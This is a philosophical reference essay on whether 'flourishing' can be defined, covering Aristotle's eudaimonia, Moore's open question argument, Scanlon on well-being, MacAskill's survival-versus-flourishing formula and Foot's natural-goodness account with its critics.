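# Can "flourishing" be defined, or does it only stand for whatever is good?

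## The word, its history and what a definition would have to do

Human flourishing means a life, or a future, going well as a whole. People call it the goal of a life, of education, of government and lately of artificial intelligence, but they disagree about what it consists in, and some doubt that the word has any content of its own. The disagreement is older than the English word. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* that almost everyone calls the highest good that action can achieve eudaimonia, usually translated as "happiness", and equates it with living well and doing well. He also observed that people disagree about what eudaimonia is. Many say pleasure, wealth or honour, and the same person often says health when ill and wealth when poor.

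Agreeing on a name settles very little, so Aristotle asked what something must be like to deserve it. Such a thing must be final, meaning that people choose it for itself and never as a means to something else. Wealth and flutes fail this test because people want them for what they can do with them. Honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues come closer, because people would choose each of them even if nothing followed from it. But people also choose them because they expect them to bring happiness, whereas nobody chooses happiness in order to get honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle's Ethics* adds the other half of the condition, that all other goods are desirable for the sake of the final one.

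The highest good must also be self-sufficient, which for Aristotle means that it makes a life desirable and "lacking in nothing" even when nothing else accompanies it. The life he has in mind includes parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens. He argues that if happiness were one good among others, adding even the smallest further good would produce a larger total, which would be more desirable than happiness alone. But happiness is the most desirable thing there is, so it cannot be one good among others. This is a problem for anyone who identifies happiness with a single good such as pleasure, since a pleasant life seems to get better when a friend comes into it. A hedonist can reply that the friend improves the life only by making it more pleasant, and the self-sufficiency condition alone is not enough to establish who is right.

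The third condition is a complete life, since one fine day does not make a person happy any more than one swallow makes a summer. Aristotle added it after giving his own answer, which starts from the function of a human being. Grech (2010), in *Aristotle's Eudaimonia and Two Conceptions of Happiness*, sets out two readings of "complete". The first requires only that the life be long enough for excellent activity to amount to eudaimonia. The second also requires goods such as friends and health, which depend partly on luck.

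These conditions are formal, in that they describe the position of the highest good but leave open what occupies it. Aristotle knew this, and remarked that to call happiness the chief good "seems a platitude" until someone gives a clearer account. Still, finality alone is enough to rule out money-making as the goal of life. He needed further arguments to reject honour, which he thought depends too much on the people who bestow it, and virtue, which a person could possess while asleep for a lifetime or while suffering the worst misfortunes.

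### From eudaimonia to "flourishing"

The philosopher John Cooper, whom Grech quotes, objected in 1975 to translating eudaimonia as "happiness" because English speakers tend to take that word for a state of mind, and often a passing one. In that sense, a dog that has just buried its bone is happy. Cooper used "flourishing" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Virtue Ethics* gives a related reason for preferring "flourishing". If a woman thinks she is happy, then she is, unless she is deceiving herself, but she can be wrong about whether she is healthy or flourishing. Eudaimonia is like health in this respect. "Flourishing" also has a drawback, since animals and even plants can flourish, while eudaimonia may be possible only for rational beings.

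The word was also used outside translation. In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published "Modern Moral Philosophy", an attack on the ethics of her day that helped to revive interest in the virtues. Cadilha, in *Anscombe reading Aristotle*, quotes her complaint that philosophy had a "huge gap" where it needed an account of human nature, of human action and "above all of human 'flourishing'". *Human Flourishing* (1969) took up her demand for a determinate idea of flourishing and looked outside philosophy, to psychiatric writers who might help explain what it is for an individual to flourish, for a community to flourish, and for an individual to flourish in spite of the community.

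From the early 2000s, psychologists such as Corey Keyes and Martin Seligman used "flourishing" to mean a high level of mental health or well-being, which they could measure with questionnaires. Economists and policy makers also adopted the word. When a philosopher and a survey designer speak of flourishing today, they may therefore mean the same thing, or the philosopher may mean the highest human good and the survey designer a range of questionnaire scores.

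### Concept and conception

Two people can disagree about whether a monk or a merchant flourishes only if they have some shared understanding of the word. Philosophers call this shared understanding the concept, and they call a particular account of what satisfies it a conception. Aristotle's three conditions belong to the concept of eudaimonia, while "pleasure", "honour" and "virtuous activity" are rival conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on this distinction when it classes the belief that living well consists largely in physical pleasure or luxury as a mistaken conception of eudaimonia, since someone who holds that belief understands the word but has the wrong theory.

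Whether flourishing can be defined is therefore a question about conceptions. Everyone in the debate can grant that the word has a role, but they disagree about whether anyone can state and defend something more definite than that.

### Constituent, cause and measure

Suppose a retired teacher has two close friends and a modest pension, and rates her satisfaction with her life at eight out of ten in a survey. All three facts bear on whether she flourishes, but in different ways.

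Her friendships may be a constituent of her flourishing, that is, part of what it is for her life to go well. Her income is more plausibly a cause. It pays for heating and for the train to see her friends, and if she could have these things free, she would lose nothing by losing the money. We can test friendship the same way by imagining a pill that gave her the cheerfulness and good health her friends now bring her. Friendship is a constituent if her life would still be worse without the friends, and only a cause if it would be just as good. The score is a measure of how her life is going, and if she misread the scale and ticked a three, her life would be no worse. A definition states the constituents and how they combine, so neither a list of causes nor a questionnaire is a definition, even if the questionnaire measures flourishing well.

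Aristotle already wrote of "happiness and its constituents" in the *Rhetoric*, but it can be hard to tell whether a good is a constituent of happiness or only contributes to it. Scholars disagree, for example, about how he treats friends. Richard Kraut, as Grech reports his view, takes Aristotle to hold that misfortune lessens a person's eudaimonia only by getting in the way of virtuous activity. If one of the teacher's friends died, the loss would lessen her flourishing only to the extent that grief or loneliness kept her from acting well. Grech disagrees, and points to a passage where Aristotle describes the lack of certain goods as a stain on happiness and mentions good friends who have died. On that reading, the friend's death takes away part of her flourishing even if she acts as well as before. No survey could settle this, because both sides can accept the same facts about bereaved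 people. A good can also be both, since friendship may be part of a good life and also keep a person healthy.

### Vague and vacuous

A common complaint about "flourishing" is that nobody can say exactly where it begins. No rule fixes how many friends the teacher needs, for example, or how close they must be. The word is vague in the same way as "tall" and "bald", with clear cases, clear non-cases and disputed cases in between. Aristotle expected this, and thought that an educated person asks only for as much precision as the subject allows.

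Vacuity is a more serious charge than vagueness, because a vacuous word rules nothing out. If flourishing is "whatever makes a life good", it could be the life of a monk, a merchant, a teacher or anyone else whose life somebody is prepared to call good. "A complete life of virtuous activity" is vague, since it gives no number of years and no exact degree of virtue, but it clearly excludes a man who sleeps through his life. The two charges need separate answers. Borderline cases do not prove that a word is empty, and pointing out that all words have borderline cases does not show that a particular word has content.

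### Four tests for a definition

To compare the rival accounts it helps to have a fixed yardstick. The one in this reference has four tests, which are its own and not the doctrine of any school:

1. The definition states what flourishing consists in, without circularity.
2. It excludes some lives that others have called flourishing.
3. It does not contradict itself about the same life.
4. People can accept its verdicts in clear cases on reflection.

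"Flourishing is when life is good" fails the first test, because anyone who needs an explanation of "flourishing" needs one of "good life" too. But philosophers disagree about how much the test forbids. On a strict view, a definition must explain flourishing without using any evaluative words. Many virtue ethicists reject this demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes eudaimonia as an avowedly value-laden concept, with virtue as at least part of it, so nobody can first define it in neutral terms and then ask whether virtue helps bring it about. On this more permissive view, a definition may use other value words as long as it does not depend on the word it defines.

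The proviso has some force. If someone defines flourishing as a life of virtue, and then defines the virtues as the traits that enable people to flourish, the definitions are circular. Other accounts of virtue avoid this circularity. Some philosophers explain the virtues as the traits that make a person responsive to the demands of the world, others as the traits that make someone a good specimen of humankind. Neither explanation uses "flourishing", but both still use value words, so they will not satisfy a strict critic.

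A definition has content that matters in argument, and so passes the second test, when it rules out a life that somebody took to be flourishing. Ruling out a life of unbroken agony is not enough, because any account can do that. Virtue ethicists go further when they call a life devoted to bodily pleasure wasted. They concede that they have no conclusive argument for this from premises that a happy hedonist would grant, but a definition can pass the test without one.

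The third test is for contradiction, which can arise when a definition has several parts. If close friendship is enough for flourishing and chronic illness is enough to prevent it, a chronically ill woman with close friends both flourishes and does not. Whoever proposes the definition has to say which condition overrides the other, or how much each one counts. A person can, however, flourish at forty and not at seventy without contradiction.

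Aristotle applied something like the fourth test when he said that nobody would call a virtuous man in the greatest misery happy, "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs". Kraut turned the same kind of test on Aristotle, arguing that by his standard children and people with permanent disabilities could not count as happy, however content they were and however well they did with the abilities they had. Grech answers that Kraut makes the standard narrower than it is, because Aristotle thought eudaimonia was open to many people, not only philosophers. Both treat an unacceptable verdict as evidence against a theory. The words "on reflection" matter because a first reaction may be mere habit, and a good definition may give someone reason to change it. Without those words, no definition could pass both the fourth test and the second, because it could not exclude a life that anyone was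 used to admiring.

### Five positions

Five answers to the question in the title have serious defenders. On the placeholder view, "flourishing" only stands for whatever outcomes turn out to be good, and adds nothing about which outcomes those are. Those who define it from human nature hold that people flourish by exercising characteristically human capacities well. Others define it from the person's own standpoint, so that a life goes well when the person living it enjoys it, gets what she wants from it or judges it to be going well. A fourth group lists goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, that make a life better whether or not the person wants them, although hybrid versions also require that she enjoy or endorse them. Contextualists hold that the word has a definite content only within a context, such as a culture, a practice or a purpose, and that no single definition fits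 them all.

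## The view that "flourishing" only marks a place for whatever is good

Even if "flourishing" only stands for whatever makes a life good, the word is still useful, just as the phrase "the murderer" helps detectives organise their search before they have a suspect. But "the murderer" is a poor answer to the question of who did it, and critics complain that naming flourishing as the goal of policy or schooling is uninformative in the same way.

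### Putting the definition in place of the word

We can test the complaint on a current definition. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) define flourishing as a state, reached to a greater or lesser degree, in which "all aspects of a person's life are good", including the communities and surroundings the person lives in. Both work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, whose short questionnaire researchers have used in many countries.

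If "flourishing" is replaced by its definition, "policy should promote flourishing" becomes "policy should promote a state in which all aspects of people's lives are good". Suppose a government has money either to lengthen parental leave or to cut income tax. One minister thinks that time with small children matters more to a good life, and the other thinks that control over one's own earnings does. Both can accept either version of the sentence, and the definition gives neither of them an argument against the other. A libertarian might reject both versions because she thinks that making lives good is not the state's business. But her objection is to "policy should promote", and she would make it whatever the good life turned out to be.

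We do learn a little from the substitution. Because flourishing covers "all aspects" of a life, a government that looks only at income leaves some of it out. VanderWeele and Teubner hold that good communities are part of a good life, not only something that helps people live well. Flourishing also comes in degrees. In *Human flourishing and public health*, a podcast episode from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, VanderWeele gives a shorter version of the definition that doesn't mention degrees. On that version nobody flourishes, since every life has some aspect that is not good. The longer version avoids this by treating full flourishing as an ideal that no one reaches.

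The definition leaves open which aspects a life has and when an aspect counts as good. Suppose a critic objects that the order of events matters, because a life that starts in misery and ends in success seems better than one with the same goods in reverse. A defender can reply that the order of events is another aspect of a life. He can give the same reply whenever a critic says the definition leaves something out, so no objection of this kind can refute it.

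The definition is also circular, like "flourishing is when life is good". Other synonyms have the same problem. On the Templeton World Charity Foundation's website, one of the Harvard program's founders equates "human flourishing" with "complete human wellbeing", which won't help anyone who doesn't understand the first phrase.

VanderWeele adds a list of domains to the definition. *Does the good life feel good?* quotes a 2017 passage in which he argues that flourishing, "however conceived", requires doing well in at least five domains, including health and close relationships. All of the substantive content in this account comes from the list. VanderWeele and Teubner urge developers to stop making most companion chatbots because, they argue, such products crowd out face-to-face relationships. That argument would be just as strong without the definition's sentence about all aspects of life.

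### Moore's open question

Perhaps VanderWeele and Teubner simply chose a weak definition, and a better one would say something definite. The British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was writing about "good", not "flourishing", and his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some description, for example "pleasant".
2. Then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" asks the same thing as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
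3. Nobody who understands the second question can be in doubt about the answer.
4. People who understand the first question perfectly well can be in doubt about the answer.
5. So the two questions differ, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore thought that the same would happen with any other description, and concluded that "good" has no definition.

Suppose we define flourishing as exercising one's human capacities well. Imagine a surgeon who reasons brilliantly, serves her city, keeps her promises to her friends and finds every day joyless. Someone who grants all this can still ask whether she flourishes. The same question remains open if we define flourishing as getting everything one wants, or as having every item on some list of goods. By contrast, "Her life is going well as a whole, but does she flourish?" would puzzle anyone who knew the word. Only uninformative definitions seem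 to close the question, such as "a life that goes well" or "a life all of whose aspects are good".

That is a serious dilemma for anyone who wants to define flourishing, but the word could still have content even if Moore was right. Moore thought "good" had content, and he compared it to "yellow", which he also thought nobody could define but which still applies to lemons and not to the sky. A defender of the placeholder view must therefore also show that a word of this kind can get its content only from a definition, which Moore's argument does not establish.

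The argument also has a well-known flaw. A question can feel open because the speaker does not yet know something, so the feeling does not prove that two words stand for different things. In 1700, someone who knew how to use the word "water" could have wondered whether water was a compound of two gases, even though it is one.

Moore's defenders can answer that he was asking about meaning, whereas chemists had to discover the composition of water. But definitions that need no experiment can be informative too. A child who can pick out circles may have to think before agreeing that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. A moment's doubt about a definition therefore doesn't refute it, since a correct definition can teach people something.

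The fact that people can ask whether the surgeon flourishes does not alone refute the definition. Their answer matters more. If they think about her life for a long time and still say no, that counts against the definition, as a contrary experiment counts against a theory in chemistry. If they come to agree that she does flourish, the definition was right even though the question was open. The reply to Moore leaves room for a definition but does not support any particular one, and philosophers have no way of choosing between the candidates that is as decisive as a chemist's experiments.

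### Anscombe's gap

In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe admitted that she could not explain what flourishing is. She urged philosophers to give up the special moral sense of "ought", which she thought had lost its point once people stopped believing in a divine lawgiver. They could ask instead whether an action was unjust. Someone may then ask why he should be just, and a follower of Aristotle will answer that human beings need justice in order to flourish. To defend that answer, a philosopher has to know what flourishing is. Anscombe thought that nobody could yet explain this, and of all the concepts that still needed explaining, flourishing seemed to her the most doubtful.

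The admission carries some weight because Anscombe wanted such an account to exist. But she said only that it was missing, not that it was impossible, and she was willing to use the word without it. She found it hard to believe that a man who is hungry, poor, friendless and in pain is flourishing, so for her the word already ruled something out. She also saw that harder cases don't allow the same confidence. A man may say that he needs something he can get only by acting unjustly. It is not obvious that he is wrong, and without an account of flourishing it is difficult to see how anyone could convince him that he is.

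### Scanlon on how little the concept does

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) argues that "well-being", meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it, might have a perfectly good meaning and still not help people decide how to live. He repeats the argument in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

Scanlon calls well-being an "inclusive good", meaning that it consists of other things that are good in their own right, not because they contribute to it. For example, someone may say that she listens to music because she enjoys it. It would be true but rather strange for her to add that a life with enjoyment in it is better, because enjoyment was already a reason. The same holds for friendship and for success in one's work. Scanlon concludes that the idea of a person's well-being is "transparent" from her own standpoint, meaning that when she looks at it closely, she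 sees only the particular things in it.

One might reply that we need the idea as a common measure, so that a gain in one part of life can make up for a loss in another. Scanlon answers that giving up comfort today for the sake of one's health in twenty years feels like a sacrifice, just as giving it up for a friend does. If comfort mattered only as a contribution to one's total well-being, giving it up for more well-being later would not be a sacrifice.

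Scanlon thinks the concept is least definite in large decisions, such as whether to become a doctor or a painter, though it might seem more useful there. Much of a person's well-being depends on success in her main aims, which she has not chosen yet. She can consult only an abstract notion containing what he calls "place holders", such as success in her main rational aims, whatever these may be. Tolstoy's Ivan Ilyich looks back on his life with horror because he spent it on things that now seem unimportant to him, not because it lacked accomplishment in general.

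Scanlon also denies that well-being is a "master value", a single good that gives everything else its value. Pure mathematics is worth doing because it is a serious attempt to understand deep questions. Devoting years to it may also improve the mathematician's life, but it would be odd to say that the questions are deep for that reason.

Rodogno (2007) replies that if well-being mattered so little in deliberation, an important family of ethical theories would be in trouble. Rodogno adds that much of Scanlon's case depends on the claim that well-being is an inclusive good, and this seems right. A good can consist of other goods and still be worth thinking about as a whole. The retired teacher of the previous section might have friends, health and interesting work available to her but be unable to fit them all into one week, and she may then want to know which combination makes for the best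 life. Scanlon would say that she needs only to weigh her reasons for each. It is hard to say whether that differs from asking what would make her life go best or is only another description of the same thing.

Scanlon's argument is also weaker where people now talk most about flourishing. He grants that well-being matters more to a parent or a benefactor than to the person whose well-being it is, and governments and schools are in this position too. Someone who restored a city's buildings for a resident's sake would have to think about whether this benefited the resident, while the resident would want them restored for the city's sake. Even so, Scanlon doubts that one notion of well-being will serve everyone in the benefactor's position. The measures that political philosophers use, such as income and basic liberties, depend on views about what institutions owe to people, and two people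 can score the same on them while one has a much better life.

"Flourishing" often means something wider than well-being in Scanlon's sense, which makes it even harder to use the word to guide choices. Scanlon distinguishes the life that is best for a person from the life most worth choosing, which may involve a sacrifice, for example to look after a relative. If a flourishing life is the one that is best for a person, flourishing is one consideration among several, but if it is the life most worth choosing, the advice to choose a flourishing life is only advice to choose the life most worth choosing.

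### A placeholder on purpose

Some writers deliberately use "flourishing" as a placeholder. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) asks how people who want the long-term future to go well should divide their efforts between "surviving" and "flourishing". "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all future value, such as extinction. "Flourishing" is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future.

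Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement from the research organisation that published the series, derives the formula. Give a future lost to catastrophe the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. Write S for Surviving and F for Flourishing. The expected value of the future is then

S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = S × F.

The derivation leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries. Assuming we cannot affect that chance, including it would multiply the value of every option by the same number, which would not change which option is best.

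In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80%, and the future given survival has 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 0.10, so the loss from non-survival is 0.02. Leaving the risk alone but making any surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, so the loss from non-flourishing is 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the future given survival from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

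This calculation doesn't depend on what makes a future good. A hedonist, a Catholic and an environmentalist could all use the formula, and anyone who accepts the two inputs has to accept the 36. The ratio of the two losses is S(1 − F) to F(1 − S), so non-flourishing is the larger problem exactly when S is larger than F. This is why Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* warns that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. If S and F are both 10%, for example, the two losses are equal.

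*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) explains amounts of value in terms of gambles. A future has 10% of the value of the best feasible future if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of that best future and a 90% chance of extinction. This explains what the number means, but a person has to know what she values to decide which gamble is as good as which future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own examples make this clear. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, such a future might be close to the best possible, and a future of friendship, striving and discovery might waste most of its resources. If autonomy and achievement matter in themselves, the happiness machines could lose almost everything of value. Suppose, then, that two forecasters both expect the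 happiness machines and agree about every other fact. The hedonist might put F at 90% and her opponent might put it at 1%. With survival at 80%, the formula gives them very different results:

| Value of the future if we survive (F) | Loss from non-survival | Loss from non-flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.792 | 396 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

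For the opponent, non-flourishing is a far larger problem than the risk of catastrophe, but for the hedonist it is less than half as large. They could also disagree about survival, because Forethought counts a future as lost if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If conscious, contented machines replaced humanity, the hedonist could count that as survival, but someone who values only human lives could not. The model also assumes that F is above zero, which someone who gives enough weight to suffering might deny.

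MacAskill could accept most of this. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and he warns against committing to any one vision of them. His estimate is meant to reflect uncertainty across many moral theories. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that he once put it below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after hearing new arguments about whether future people would agree on what is good or bargain with one another, and then settled on 5–10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible theories are hard to satisfy, so that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best on any of them. If they are right, someone could reach a low figure for F without choosing between the theories. But she would still have to know what the theories are, how demanding each one is and how seriously to take it, and she could not learn any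 of this from the word "Flourishing".

MacAskill's usage also differs from the everyday one. On his usage, a future with 10% of the possible value has some amount of Flourishing, although we would not normally say that a plant at a tenth of its potential is flourishing. His term works more like "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that philosophers can use that term even of a person in terrible agony, whose well-being is then negative.

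### What a formal concept can rule out

The best reply to the placeholder view is that the concept is formal but not therefore empty. A detective who does not know who the murderer is may still be able to rule out half the suspects because they could not have reached the victim. Aristotle's condition of finality similarly rules out money, because we seek money for the sake of other things.

The requirement that flourishing be good for the person who flourishes rules out more theories. Scanlon imagines someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, or wants blue to have been Napoleon's favourite colour. His life is no better if these desires come true, apart from any pleasure he takes in believing that they have. The star's composition does matter to the life of an astronomer who has spent her career on a theory about it, because it bears on whether her life's work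 succeeded. So the simplest desire theory, on which a life goes better whenever any of the person's desires comes true, is mistaken, and we can see this without first settling what a good life consists of.

Starting from the idea that well-being belongs to someone, the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that theories which make some things good for a person regardless of her attitudes cannot explain why they are good for *her*. This would rule out all objective lists. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, replies that Sumner has not shown this. A defender of such a list seems able to answer that friendship is good for the teacher because it is her friendship and part of her life, and that her friends make no difference to how well a stranger's life goes. This connects the good to her without making it depend on whether she wants it. Sumner could insist that only her own attitudes can make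 the right kind of connection, but then he is relying on a particular theory of well-being and not just on the idea that well-being belongs to someone.

Scanlon's example of false friends shows the same limit. He thinks that a man whose supposed friends skilfully deceive him has a worse life than a man who is equally happy with true friends. Most people agree, and Scanlon treats it as a fixed point for any plausible theory that experience is not all that matters. But he calls this a substantive claim, which a person could deny without misunderstanding what well-being is. A hedonist who says that the two lives are equally good may be wrong, but he is still talking about well-being.

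"Flourishing" is therefore not vacuous in the strict sense, since even its formal role rules out money as the final goal and the fulfilment of idle wishes as a benefit. But the placeholder view is right that this role is not enough to decide between the answers people seriously defend. The monk and the merchant can each describe a life that is final, self-sufficient and good for the person living it. To show that one of them is mistaken, a philosopher needs a further premise about what human beings are, what they want or what is worth having.

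## Definitions from human nature

Such a premise might come from human nature. A gardener who knows how roses grow can tell a flourishing rose from a sickly one without first settling what is worth having in general. Human beings are living things too, so perhaps to flourish is to live well as a human being, and we can learn what that involves from facts about human life. This is the most ambitious of the positive definitions because it would set one standard for everyone, and a person could be wrong about whether her own life meets it.

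### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle's own definition of happiness is of this kind, and it depends on finding the function of a human being. The Greek word *ergon* means a thing's characteristic work or activity, and it doesn't imply that anyone designed the thing for a purpose. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
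2. Human beings have a function.
3. That function is an activity of the soul which follows or involves reason.
4. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member, but performs it well.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it in accordance with the virtue, or excellence, that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. If there are several virtues, it is activity in accordance with the best and most complete.

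Aristotle supports the second premise mainly by asking whether a human being can lack a function when carpenters and tanners have one, and whether the whole person can lack one when the eye, the hand and the foot each have one. These comparisons are weak. A carpenter has a function because he took up a trade, and an eye has one because it serves the animal it belongs to, but a human being as such has no trade and is not an organ of anything. The second premise is easier to accept if a function is only a characteristic way of living, since every species has one. But then the first premise is harder to accept, because something can be characteristic of a species without being good.

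Aristotle reaches the third premise by elimination. "Soul" here means whatever makes a body alive, so plants have souls too. Human beings share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with horses and oxen. What remains is the active life of the part that has reason. For Aristotle, that includes both the part that thinks and the part that can obey thought. In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams objected that making fire and killing things for fun are just as peculiar to human beings. A defender can reply that reason is different because it changes how people do everything else. They eat, court and bring up children for reasons that they can state and criticise. This explains well why any description of human life has to mention reason, but it doesn't show that using reason well is what makes a life good.

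The fourth premise is harmless: a lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well. The fifth is also harmless if "virtue" has the broad sense of the Greek *aretē*, in which sharpness is a virtue in a knife. In that sense the conclusion does not yet mention justice or generosity, and a fraudster who plans brilliantly seems to satisfy it. Later in the *Ethics*, Aristotle says such a man is merely clever and lacks practical wisdom, because his ends are bad. But to draw that distinction we must already know which ends are good, which the function argument was supposed to help us find out.

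The first premise also leaves a gap between doing something well and benefiting from it. A good flute-player plays well, but playing may not be good *for her*, and she might be happier if she gave it up. Living is not a job that one can give up, so the gap is narrower for a whole life, but it remains because people sometimes act admirably and suffer terribly for it.

### From wolves to promises

Philippa Foot made the best-known modern attempt to fill the gap that her friend and Oxford colleague Elizabeth Anscombe had complained of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) recounts that Foot had argued since the 1950s that people cannot intelligibly call just anything good. If a man says he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, nobody can take this for a moral judgement until he connects the clasping with some human good or harm. In *Natural Goodness*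 (2001), Foot looked for the source of the standard in a form of evaluation that applies only to living things, as Voorhoeve explains in *Conversations on Ethics* (2009). An oak's deep roots are good because of the part they play in the oak's life, whether or not anybody wants an oak, whereas a knife is good because it serves the people who use it.

Foot took the logic of such evaluations from the American philosopher Michael Thompson, who studied sentences like "the wolf hunts in packs" and called them natural-historical judgements. As Millum (2006) explains in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, these judgements are about a species, not any particular animal, and their present tense is timeless, as in a field guide. They also do not mean that all, most or some members of the species have the feature. "Human beings have 32 teeth" is true although most people lack the full set. Thompson's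 own example, which Woodcock (2018) repeats in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, is a jellyfish that has 140 tentacles, even if the average number has never been 140 and most of the eggs die before they develop.

Andreou (2006), in *Getting On in a Varied World*, explains why "bobcats have this feature" cannot be translated as "most bobcats have this feature". If bobcats have one feature and bobcats have another, then bobcats have both. But most bobcats can have one feature, and most can have another, without most having both. If each of fifty independent traits occurs in 90% of bobcats, only about 0.5% of bobcats have all fifty (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), yet a field guide can correctly ascribe all fifty to "the bobcat".

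Thompson next infers defects in individuals from facts about their species. If the wolf hunts in packs and this wolf does not, then this wolf is defective in that respect. A missing sting is a defect in a worker bee but not in a wolf, because stings belong to the life of the worker bee. Foot noticed that this inference counts too many things as defects. The heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. She therefore limited the inference to features that have a function in the life of the species, which for plants and animals means features that contribute to development, self-maintenance or reproduction.

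Foot then applied the same pattern to the human will. Human beings depend on one another as wolves in a pack do. A wolf that eats its share but takes no part in the hunt is defective, and so is a person who relies on other people's promises and breaks his own. People need a way to get others to do things they cannot force them to do, and promising is one. Injustice is thus a defect of the will, much as short sight is a defect of the eyes. This holds even though breaking a promise sometimes benefits the person who breaks it. Swiftness is likewise a good quality in deer, even though the swiftest deer may be the one that runs into the trap.

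In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse says that we evaluate a social animal by whether its parts, actions, emotions and desires serve four ends in the way characteristic of its species: its own survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. She applies the same four ends to human character traits. Courage, for instance, counts as a virtue because it helps people protect themselves, their children and their neighbours.

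So far this is an account of good human beings, and philosophers disagree about whether it is also an account of good human lives. As Andreou notes, Hursthouse thinks that human nature is harmonious, so that natural goodness and eudaimonia go together. Foot does not go so far. She thinks that Germans who were executed after refusing to collaborate with the Nazis sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another. If the first sense is the one that matters for flourishing, a person can be an excellent human being without flourishing, and a definition of natural goodness is only part of a definition of flourishing.

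### Which natural facts count?

Human beings cooperate, but they also bully, deceive and abandon one another. Foot has to treat cooperation as the standard and the other behaviours as departures from it, and Andreou argues that Foot has not justified this. In some moths that hatch two broods a year, the spring caterpillars eat oak catkins and grow to look like them, while the summer ones eat leaves and grow to look like twigs. Neither form is a defective version of the other. Andreou suggests that just and unjust people might similarly both be sound human types, each suited to different circumstances.

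A healthy animal can also protect its young at one time and neglect them at another. Foot's example of a defective parent is a lioness that neglects her cubs, but Andreou cites research on robins and swallows which suggests that a mother who tries to rear every chick does not always raise the most. A bird may drive a predator from her nest and then let an older chick kill the youngest. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy similarly explains the killing of newborn girls or boys by human mothers as an extreme case of investing more in the offspring that will contribute more to the mother's reproductive success. If this explanation is right, some infanticide serves reproduction, which is the kind of function Foot requires.

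Andreou's evidence does not establish that cruelty is natural in Foot's sense. Much of it concerns birds and insects, and a plausible explanation of infanticide by its benefits can still be wrong. But Foot claims that facts about the species favour justice, so she has to show that injustice has no comparable function. Her remark that people cannot get on without justice does not show this, because they might need a certain amount of both.

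Millum reaches a similar result from evolutionary theory. On the definition he adopts, a trait's function is roughly the effect that caused natural selection to preserve it. The function of a sparrow's mottled feathers is camouflage, because sparrows that had them escaped predators more often. Selection rarely pushes a trait to its maximum. A deer with longer legs and less fat would run faster, but it would store less energy and take longer to mature, so a well-functioning deer is only as fast as helps it survive and reproduce. Selection limits honesty in the same way. People lose partners if they always break promises, but they miss out on gains if they never cheat strangers who won't find out. By this standard, a well-functioning human being is moderately honest, and we could criticise a man for his kindness to strangers. Millum finds this absurd and concludes that "well-functioning" and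 "morally good" are different kinds of praise.

Foot and Thompson anticipated part of this and denied that natural-historical judgements are about evolution. Calling something an adaptation describes the species' past, whereas stating its function describes the part it plays in the species' life now. They are right that the two can differ, and no one means reproductive success by a good life. But the distinction alone is not enough to defend Foot's view, because if function means contributing to survival and reproduction now, Millum's moderately honest man may do better by that standard too.

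Foot's better reply is that human good is not the same as the good of a plant or an animal. If reproduction is one of the ends of human life, childlessness looks like a plain failure. Foot thinks the inability to have children is a defect, but the choice not to have them need not be, since a person's work, for example, may give her good reason to renounce family life. Foot also says that people who lacked the imagination to follow stories, join in songs or laugh at jokes might survive and reproduce but would still be deprived. Most readers will agree, but nothing about survival or reproduction makes such people deprived, so she must be judging them by some other standard.

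Hursthouse's version raises the same question. She says the characteristic human way of living is a rational way, meaning any way we can rightly see as good. Being common does not justify aggression, because people can ask whether it is good and conclude that it is not. This answers the objection, but only because her description of what is characteristic of human beings already includes the word "rightly".

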